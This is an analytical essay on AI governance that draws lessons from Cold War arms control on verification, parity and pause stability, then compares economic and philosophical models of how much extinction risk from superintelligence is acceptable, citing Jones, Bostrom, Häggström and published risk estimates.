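Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy researchers. They saw the field as loosely split between people concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with later dangers from much more capable systems. They argued that policymakers see a divided field as a collection of interest groups, and they contrasted two historical cases. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two scientists helped turn uncertainties about nanotechnology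 into a dispute between hostile camps. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA. These two cases make it plausible that unity helps, though they can't prove it.

The proposal is for urgent problems on which the deeper disagreement looks unlikely to end soon, such as military AI and technology that lets an authority secretly shape what people believe. One researcher may oppose such technology because of surveillance today, and another because it could let a single generation impose its values on everyone who comes later, but both can support the same law.

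Stix and Maas warned that the kind of agreement they proposed may break down suddenly as AI changes, because people who have not examined their disagreement do not know where it will reappear. The agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They added that anyone who recommends such an agreement is assuming that the problem is urgent and the disagreement is hard to resolve, and that others may dispute both assumptions.

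Their last warning is the most relevant to survival. Parties to a careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when they needed a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They then have less reason to discuss their differences and still have no policy, which Stix and Maas call the worst of both worlds. "AI must remain under human control" is much closer to the vague principle, while a rule that two officers must confirm each launch is closer to the certification scheme.

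Researchers who share a policy goal also have less reason to cheat than rival states do. Two governments that agree on a concrete rule without discussing their reasons still need a way to check that both are keeping it.

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to relations between East Asia and the West in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argued that cooperation requires agreement on some practical rules, which people can often reach without first agreeing on abstract values. They cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which countries with very different traditions have supported. The example shows that countries can agree on a treaty's text without sharing values, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it is weak evidence of whether powerful states would accept binding rules.

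They also thought misunderstanding accounts for more of the mistrust than people suppose. China's 2017 AI plan spoke of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions translated this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, took it to mean that China would dominate the industry. Better translation would help in such cases, but not when two governments understand each other and both want to be first.

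Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms which different cultures justify in different ways may become too "thin" to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm is stronger when several moral traditions support it, as Western and Buddhist thought can both support human rights. They accepted that Wong would be right to worry about an agreement whose parties had little moral reason for it. Their defence therefore works for an overlapping consensus but not for a truce between frightened rivals, even though both can produce the same rule.

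They suggested that avoiding threats to safety and security might be an easier place to start, since every culture cares about both, though they also wanted scholars to work on shared hopes for AI. They expected agreement on values to become much more important if anyone builds superintelligence, because its makers might have to align it with the values of humanity as a whole. Countries would have to decide what a superintelligence should value if they built one together, but not if they jointly banned it.

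## What Cold War rivals agreed, and what held

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion and how to govern, and by the mid-1960s each could have killed a large part of the other's population. If a shared wish to survive can lead enemies to make rules and keep them, it should have done so here. They signed a series of agreements, several of which lasted for decades. But both governments wanted to survive throughout the Cold War and signed only some of the proposed agreements, so something else must also have mattered.

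### The plan that failed

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, telling its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear materials and plants and send inspectors into every country. No government could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

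The United States feared that the Soviet Union would build a bomb in secret, while the Soviet Union feared a permanent American monopoly. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the plan's order, so that countries would destroy their bombs first and discuss inspection later. The two sides never agreed on who should go first. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

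*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to cement American dominance, and that an AI proposal which locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. They still consider the period remarkable because between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously discussed giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world.

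The leaders probably did not share the fear. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article on the history of the bomb, Harry Truman was only half persuaded that atomic weapons required international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence about what happens when rival leaders both believe that humanity is in danger.

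### The manifesto, the hotline and the test ban

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. Nine other scientists signed it, including the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. They wrote as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt" and asked readers to remember their humanity and forget the rest.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto appealed almost purely to survival, yet two of its eleven signatories added reservations. The manifesto called for an end to war. Joliot-Curie wanted this to cover only war as a way of settling differences between states, which left room for revolutions. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any disarmament to be balanced. The manifesto bound no government, so there was no compliance to check, but it led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs began meeting in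 1957.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive. Both governments feared starting a war by mistake, so in June 1963 they agreed to install a direct teletype line, their first agreement on nuclear danger. The hotline settled none of their quarrels, but neither side had anything to gain by cutting it. Operators checked it with regular test messages, and the two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 and later added satellite links.

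In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had frightened people in many countries, and the three governments also hoped to make it harder for others to develop the bomb. Each side could detect the banned tests from a distance, but underground tests were difficult to tell apart from earthquakes. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow would accept two or three, so the treaty left underground tests out.

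The three countries largely kept the ban and went on testing underground for more than 25 years. France and China refused to join and continued to test in the open air, with China doing so until 1980. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

### A quarrel among communists

Soviet doctrine had long held that war was inevitable while capitalism lasted. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation, which implied that communism could perish too. His colleagues, including Nikita Khrushchev, attacked the idea, and Malenkov soon returned to the official line that a war would destroy capitalism.

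By 1956 Khrushchev had pushed Malenkov aside and adopted much of his view. He told the party congress that war was no longer inevitable, and that the only alternative to peaceful coexistence was the most destructive war in history. But he still expected communism to win, through economic competition and support for revolutions abroad. Survival was an all-purpose good for Khrushchev because it let that struggle continue.

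Mao Zedong thought this conceded too much, because the United States could blackmail revolutionaries indefinitely if they always backed down for fear of nuclear war. In Moscow in November 1957, he said that even if half of humanity died, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover. The Soviet party answered in an open letter in July 1963 that the atomic bomb kills everyone within range, regardless of class. China called the test ban a fraud and tested its first bomb the following year.

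A rule that forbade only human extinction would not have ruled out the nuclear war Mao described. He did not say he would accept extinction, but he denied that nuclear war would cause it and spoke as though the revolution could be worth more than a billion deaths. It is hard to know how literally to take him, though, since Chinese leaders said they did not want such a war, and in 1964 they promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

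### Three treaties and one secret programme

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rested on the superpowers' shared fear that other countries would get nuclear weapons. Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while those that already had them kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each country negotiates the details of its inspections separately with the agency, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes.

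Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy expected. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Its heaviest demands were on countries other than the superpowers.

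In May 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit their forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. Both feared that a country with good defences might strike first, so they chose to remain vulnerable. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, about 2,350 compared with about 1,700, partly because the Americans had more bombers and could fit more warheads on each missile.

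The freeze did not cover bombers or the number of warheads per missile. Both sides added warheads, and their combined long-range total roughly doubled over the next ten years. Each country used satellites to count the other's launchers, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. It worked well enough to expose a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Moscow admitted in 1989 had broken the missile defence treaty. That treaty had been a fairly successful modus vivendi for thirty years when the United States left it in 2002 to build defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states.

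The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. Both governments could see that germs might spread beyond their targets. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States gave up little because it had nuclear weapons. The parties did not settle how much research counted as defensive. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

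The Soviet government greatly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and hid much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. The convention now has 189 parties but still has no inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a formal verification regime as politically out of reach despite decades of negotiation.

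### Gorbachev puts survival first

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, each side still suspected the other of seeking superiority, but the two leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration set no limits on weapons and did not settle their dispute over American missile defence, and nobody could verify compliance with it.

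Gorbachev then changed Soviet doctrine to match. In 1986 the party programme stopped defining peaceful coexistence as a form of class struggle. In his 1987 book *Perestroika*, Gorbachev put humanity's survival above the interests of any class. Yegor Ligachev, one of the most powerful men in the party, publicly objected in 1988 that international relations were still about class. Khrushchev had treated survival as a condition for carrying on the struggle, but Gorbachev treated it as a limit on what the struggle could justify. Rawls hoped for this kind of change, in which people revise a doctrine to fit an arrangement they have come to value.

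Gorbachev's beliefs probably influenced the arms control terms he accepted, though economic necessity may have driven the new doctrine, since the Soviet economy was in trouble and the arms race was expensive. A leader who only wanted to save money could have cut the army, which cost more than the missiles, and kept foreign inspectors out. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests for a year and a half while the Americans continued theirs. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in exchange for 846 American ones, and accepted inspections on Soviet soil that earlier leaders had refused. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

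### Did shared survival produce the agreements?

The two powers feared nuclear war for most of the Cold War, so fear alone cannot explain why they limited missiles in 1972 but not in 1960. The other conditions changed more between those years.

| Agreement | Were the superpowers roughly equal? | Could each check the other? | What did it cost them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No, only one had the bomb | Only with inspectors inside the country | A monopoly for one, the chance of a bomb for the other |
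| Hotline, 1963 | No | Yes, with test messages | Almost nothing |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No, the US was well ahead | Yes, from a distance | Little, as tests could move underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nearly | Inspectors checked countries without the bomb | Little |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Some weapons they might have built |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, in nuclear forces | No | Little for the US, more for a government that wanted germ weapons |
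| Geneva statement, 1985 | Yes | There was nothing to check | Nothing |

The superpowers did not need parity to reach agreements that required little of them. They signed two in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Parity mattered more once they discussed the size of their arsenals, because a country that is behind will not agree to stay behind. Verification seems to have mattered most for whether an agreement held. The only treaty that banned a militarily useful weapon without any way to check compliance was also the only one that a superpower broke on an enormous scale.

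Fear still contributed to these agreements. Two equal powers with good satellites have no reason to limit their missiles unless they fear war or the expense. The two sides agreed to set up the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke argues that such strong beliefs explain why governments accepted international nuclear inspections that would otherwise have seemed expensive and intrusive. A reasonable reading is that fear brought the two sides to negotiate, while parity, cost and the available means of verification determined what they could agree on. Seven cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly.

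### Why great powers usually fail to unite

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to all humanity. He called such action macrosecuritisation, which means treating something as a security threat to a group much larger than one nation. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the summary of his dissertation, which covers the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

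Sears found that success depends mainly on whether the great powers reach a consensus or remain rivals, because no world authority can act for humanity in their place. Their leaders can see the danger as a threat to humanity, which calls for joint control, or as a threat to the nation, which calls for getting the weapon first. When the second view prevails, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat."

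He named three things that affect which description wins:

- how stable the distribution of power is between states
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each description are, and what they want
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat

Three conditions were unfavourable to agreement in 1946. The war had just overturned the balance of power, American officials were divided over sharing control, and Stalin did not take the danger to humanity seriously. By 1972 power was more evenly balanced, and Nixon had decided that germ weapons were of little use.

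The main finding is close to the truism that great powers cooperate when they agree to, so most of its value lies in the three conditions. The germ weapons case also shows how hard success is to define, because governments reached a consensus on paper and one of them then built the weapons anyway. Sears died in March 2023, shortly before the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, so his AI case does not cover the diplomacy since.

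Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, consider most explanations of these failures ad hoc. They connect the problem to how people think about time, since calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out. Time also matters in the article on technological lock-in, which builds on Sears. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened everyone. By the time most accepted that it did, governments had built their defence around it and many people believed it prevented major wars. The chance of nuclear war in any one year seemed low, so each generation of leaders had a reason to keep the benefit and leave most of the danger to its successors. AI companies could reason the same way about each slightly stronger model.

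*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, uses Sears's work to argue that describing AI as a national contest helps create one. Sears's conditions make that plausible for AI, because leaders' beliefs are one of the few things that can change quickly.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the world's two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, according to Croucher (2026) in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

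Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected the offer and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. No negotiations with Russia or China have followed. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

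On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date. China has consistently rejected three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

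The sentence has lasted longer than most of the arms treaties that followed it, and agreement that nuclear war would be a disaster has remained almost constant for forty years. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the sentence in January 2022, but Croucher points out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. The Arms Control Association notes that the Shenzhen text is weaker than the 2022 statement, in which the five declared a desire to work towards a world without nuclear weapons.

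AI is entering nuclear forces at the same time. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning are now "integral" to the command's mission. Kimball warns that AI can speed up operations until humans can no longer properly oversee the decisions.

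New START ended because its term ran out, and the parties had already used the one extension it allowed, of up to five years. Finke's July 2026 survey of termination clauses covers nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties. Many allow a party to leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the party can usually judge that for itself. None sets conditions for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. Hardly anyone wants germ weapons back, so the omission matters little for them, but it would matter a great deal for a pause on AI, which many people would want to end as soon as it was safe.

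### How AI differs from warheads

Governments commissioned nuclear weapons and were their only customers, so a government that signed a treaty could carry it out by changing its own orders. But private companies build the most advanced AI and sell it to the public, so a government that agrees to a limit has to impose it on firms with a great deal of money at stake. Finke expects such firms to work hard to meet any official condition for lifting the limits, whether or not the danger has passed.

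AI also has much larger benefits than nuclear weapons. A country that gives up a thousand warheads loses a military option, but its hospitals and factories run as before. Limiting AI could delay medicines and economic growth. Finke compares an AI agreement in this respect to environmental treaties, where compliance also has short-term economic costs. Nearly every country joined the Paris climate agreement, but only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted their new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

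Checking compliance with AI limits is probably harder too. Missile silos can be counted from satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what the computers are doing. Germ weapons are a closer comparison, because the same laboratory can work on vaccines or on weapons. AI does have one physical bottleneck, the advanced chips that large training runs need, and several of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling these chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. But inspectors who look closely enough to verify a limit may also learn things that help their own country. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is rare in general.

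An AI agreement may also become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stand to gain from the pause, and they can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. But both countries keep adding computers during the pause. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months, so the leader would need much more monitoring to feel safe.

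In Gan's invented scenario, the two countries can sustain the pause for almost 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause lasts almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, they have no basis for a pause even at the start. At the original monitoring cost, shared safety research that each side can verify extends the pause to about 25 months. The model leaves out the danger of revealing secrets to inspectors, which would shorten these periods. Finke recommends a five-year agreement while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to continue. The two countries in Gan's example would need much cheaper monitoring, or other changes to the terms, to sustain a pause that long.

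## Agreeing that extinction is bad, disagreeing on how much risk to take

The minimal survival standard applies to the outcome of an AI transition, but governments have to decide before they know what that outcome will be. Two governments could accept the standard, agree that building superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and still make opposite decisions because only one of them thinks the likely benefits are worth the risk.

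Anyone who meets the d(s − e) condition, by preferring survival to extinction, has a reason to want reductions in risk that require little sacrifice. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new mathematical institute for AI safety without knowing how worried he ought to be. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, whether the chance is now 1 per cent or 50 per cent. But this reasoning doesn't settle how much risk is too much.

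### The break-even risk

Let u0 be the value of carrying on without superintelligence and u1 the value if people build it and it goes well. If everyone dies, the value is zero. With a chance p of extinction, building it is worth (1 − p)u1 on average, which is at least u0 when

p ≤ 1 − u0/u1

If a good outcome would be 25 per cent better than the present course (u1 = 1.25u0), the break-even risk is 20 per cent. If it would be ten times as good, the break-even risk is 90 per cent. Two people who would be equally horrified by extinction can therefore accept very different risks because one expects more from AI.

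That rule compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want a pause would rather launch later, once the technology is safer. Suppose a delay costs a share c of u1 and lowers the risk from p0 to p1. Launching now is worth (1 − p0)u1, and waiting is worth (1 − p1)(1 − c)u1. Waiting is better when

p0 − p1 > (1 − p1)c

If the delay loses 2 per cent of the benefits and brings the risk down to 5 per cent, it has to lower the risk by more than 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Anyone who thinks today's risk is above 6.9 per cent should therefore wait. This threshold does not depend on the ratio of u1 to u0, so someone who expects a slightly better future and someone who expects a tenfold improvement can agree on a delay, provided they agree about c.

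People who agree that extinction is bad may still disagree on how much risk to take, because c, the loss from delay, depends on whose losses they count. A civilisation that could last for millions of years loses almost nothing by starting a decade late, so someone who cares mostly about the far future sets c close to zero and will wait for almost any reduction in risk. For someone who counts only people alive today, the main loss is that some of them will die before the benefits arrive. About 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If AI would have saved them all, c is about 0.75 per cent for each year of delay.

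People who accept both formulas can still disagree about how likely disaster is and how much the benefits are worth. The formulas also leave out whether a company or government may take this gamble on everyone else's behalf.

### What extra wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses economic models to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. In this model, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio today is roughly six.

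The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they already are. If γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies during that time. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 per cent a year, society should not start using it at either value of γ.

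Jones's second model applies the break-even rule to a single risk that people take when they adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, Jones's assumptions imply that even unlimited wealth is worth an extinction risk of only 7.1 per cent, because they put an average American's well-being today at 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7. If the alternative were no growth, reaching the ceiling would be worth a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

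Longer life changes the answer because its value has no such ceiling in the model. The last column assumes that AI medicine raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Giving more weight to the future, with γ at 2, lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too. That figure is so high partly because the population also grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50 per cent.

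Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so by Jones's reasoning they should be more willing to risk extinction for it. A limit on risk that suited people in Switzerland might seem far too strict to people in Malawi, which could make a global agreement difficult.

Jones points out that his models leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post, extends his work by adding pauses. A correction in August 2025 showed that a pause is the best choice in some cases where the original code had missed it. Jones's models also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

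### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's earlier work is mostly about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves them out and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

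People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If AI medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect 1,400. Their life expectancy would then break even at an extinction risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

At a risk of 97 per cent, launching leaves life expectancy about the same but almost certainly kills everyone at once. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If people also care more about the near future, so that each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the break-even risk falls to 44 per cent.

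Bostrom then adds the option to wait. The table shows the best delay if safety research reduces the risk by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Risk if launched today | Best delay if all years count equally | Best delay if each year counts 3% less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

So even in a model that ignores future generations, the best choice is to wait for years if the risk is high and falling. If safety research makes no progress and the risk is 50 per cent, the best choice in the model depends on how people value time. It is to launch at once if all years count equally, and never to launch if each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before.

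These delays look too short. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but greatly overstates deaths in the near future, because most people are not old. The actual rate is about 1 in 130. If the risk is 20 per cent, a year's research reduces it to 18 per cent, and under the waiting formula that year's wait is worthwhile as long as c is below 2.4 per cent. With c at about 0.75 per cent, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7 per cent. The eight-month delay becomes about ten years by this rough calculation.

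Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He also thinks the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. But he warns that pauses could drive research underground or into the military, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent.

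Some of Bostrom's models also assume that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over that makes such a large gain less plausible. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. By the break-even rule, excellent health alone would justify a risk of at most about 8 per cent for them. An AI future might offer much more than health, but the case for accepting high risks depends mostly on longer life.

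### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people care about more than their own well-being. Many care about future generations, for example, whom Bostrom leaves for later work. Häggström guesses that ordinary people would think you were mad if you asked them to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

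Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where one reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied to critics that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a sound view and is worth working out separately. Another reader defended him by citing the survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. If the public mainly cares about people who are already alive, Bostrom's assumption is closer to public opinion than his critics suggest.

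Neither Bostrom nor Jones counts loss of control as a harm in itself. A kind AI that ran the world and kept everyone healthy would score u1 in their models, although the minimal survival standard would forbid that outcome.

### Limits for reactors, airliners and AI

Regulators of other technologies set far lower limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core. American and European aviation rules limit the chance of each failure likely to destroy an airliner to about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

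In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the human race would consider an extinction risk closer to "1 in 100 million per year" reasonable. That is about 80 deaths a year on average, compared with 800 million for a single 10 per cent risk. According to the journalist Tanit Koch, Russell wants developers to prove that the risk of losing control of a system is below a fixed limit before they release it. He compares this with a one in a million yearly risk of nuclear meltdown, which he thinks people accept because the benefits are clear. His figure for reactors is a hundred times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, though newer designs aim for lower risks.

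These comparisons are less decisive than they look, because a country that rejects a reactor can burn gas or build wind farms, while a cure for ageing might have no substitute. Engineers can also estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for superintelligence. For now, a limit of 1 in 100 million would therefore amount to a ban. If researchers could meet the limit within a few years, the ban would be better for almost anyone under the waiting formula. If they could not meet it within a lifetime, people who count only those now alive would have to ask whether never launching was better.

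The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2 per cent, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". He thinks a risk of that size is worth taking because AI might save humanity from other dangers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. An agreement therefore has to specify whether its limit covers one model, one year or the whole transition.

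### How likely is disaster?

Many published estimates are far above all these limits. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is about 1 per cent a year, or a million times Stuart Russell's limit. In October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the ten-year risk at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

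Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of the chance of "doom" from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field (10 to 20 per cent), Elon Musk (around 20 per cent) and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (99.99 per cent). Yann LeCun, another pioneer, called any number a wild guess and thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates may not refer to the same event, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, which some people might survive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon but gives no number.

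*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI could outperform humans at every task. This shows that serious concern is common among researchers, but not that they agree on the size of the risk.

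The draft treaty argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because society takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The treaty proposes halting the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

Whether a 10 per cent risk justifies such a long halt depends on c. At the current death rate, about 23 per cent of the people now alive would die during a 30-year halt. Someone who counts only people now alive, and expects AI to cure ageing, should therefore set c at about that level. If the halt cut the risk to 5 per cent, it would be worthwhile for them only if today's risk were above about 27 per cent. Someone who gives great weight to future generations, or doubts that AI will cure ageing, might set c below 5 per cent and support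 the halt at a risk of 10 per cent. The draft argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, so its case doesn't depend on the 10 per cent figure.

### Who may take the risk for everyone?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. AI companies, by contrast, have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking, and many of those people would refuse even if the gamble had a good expected value.

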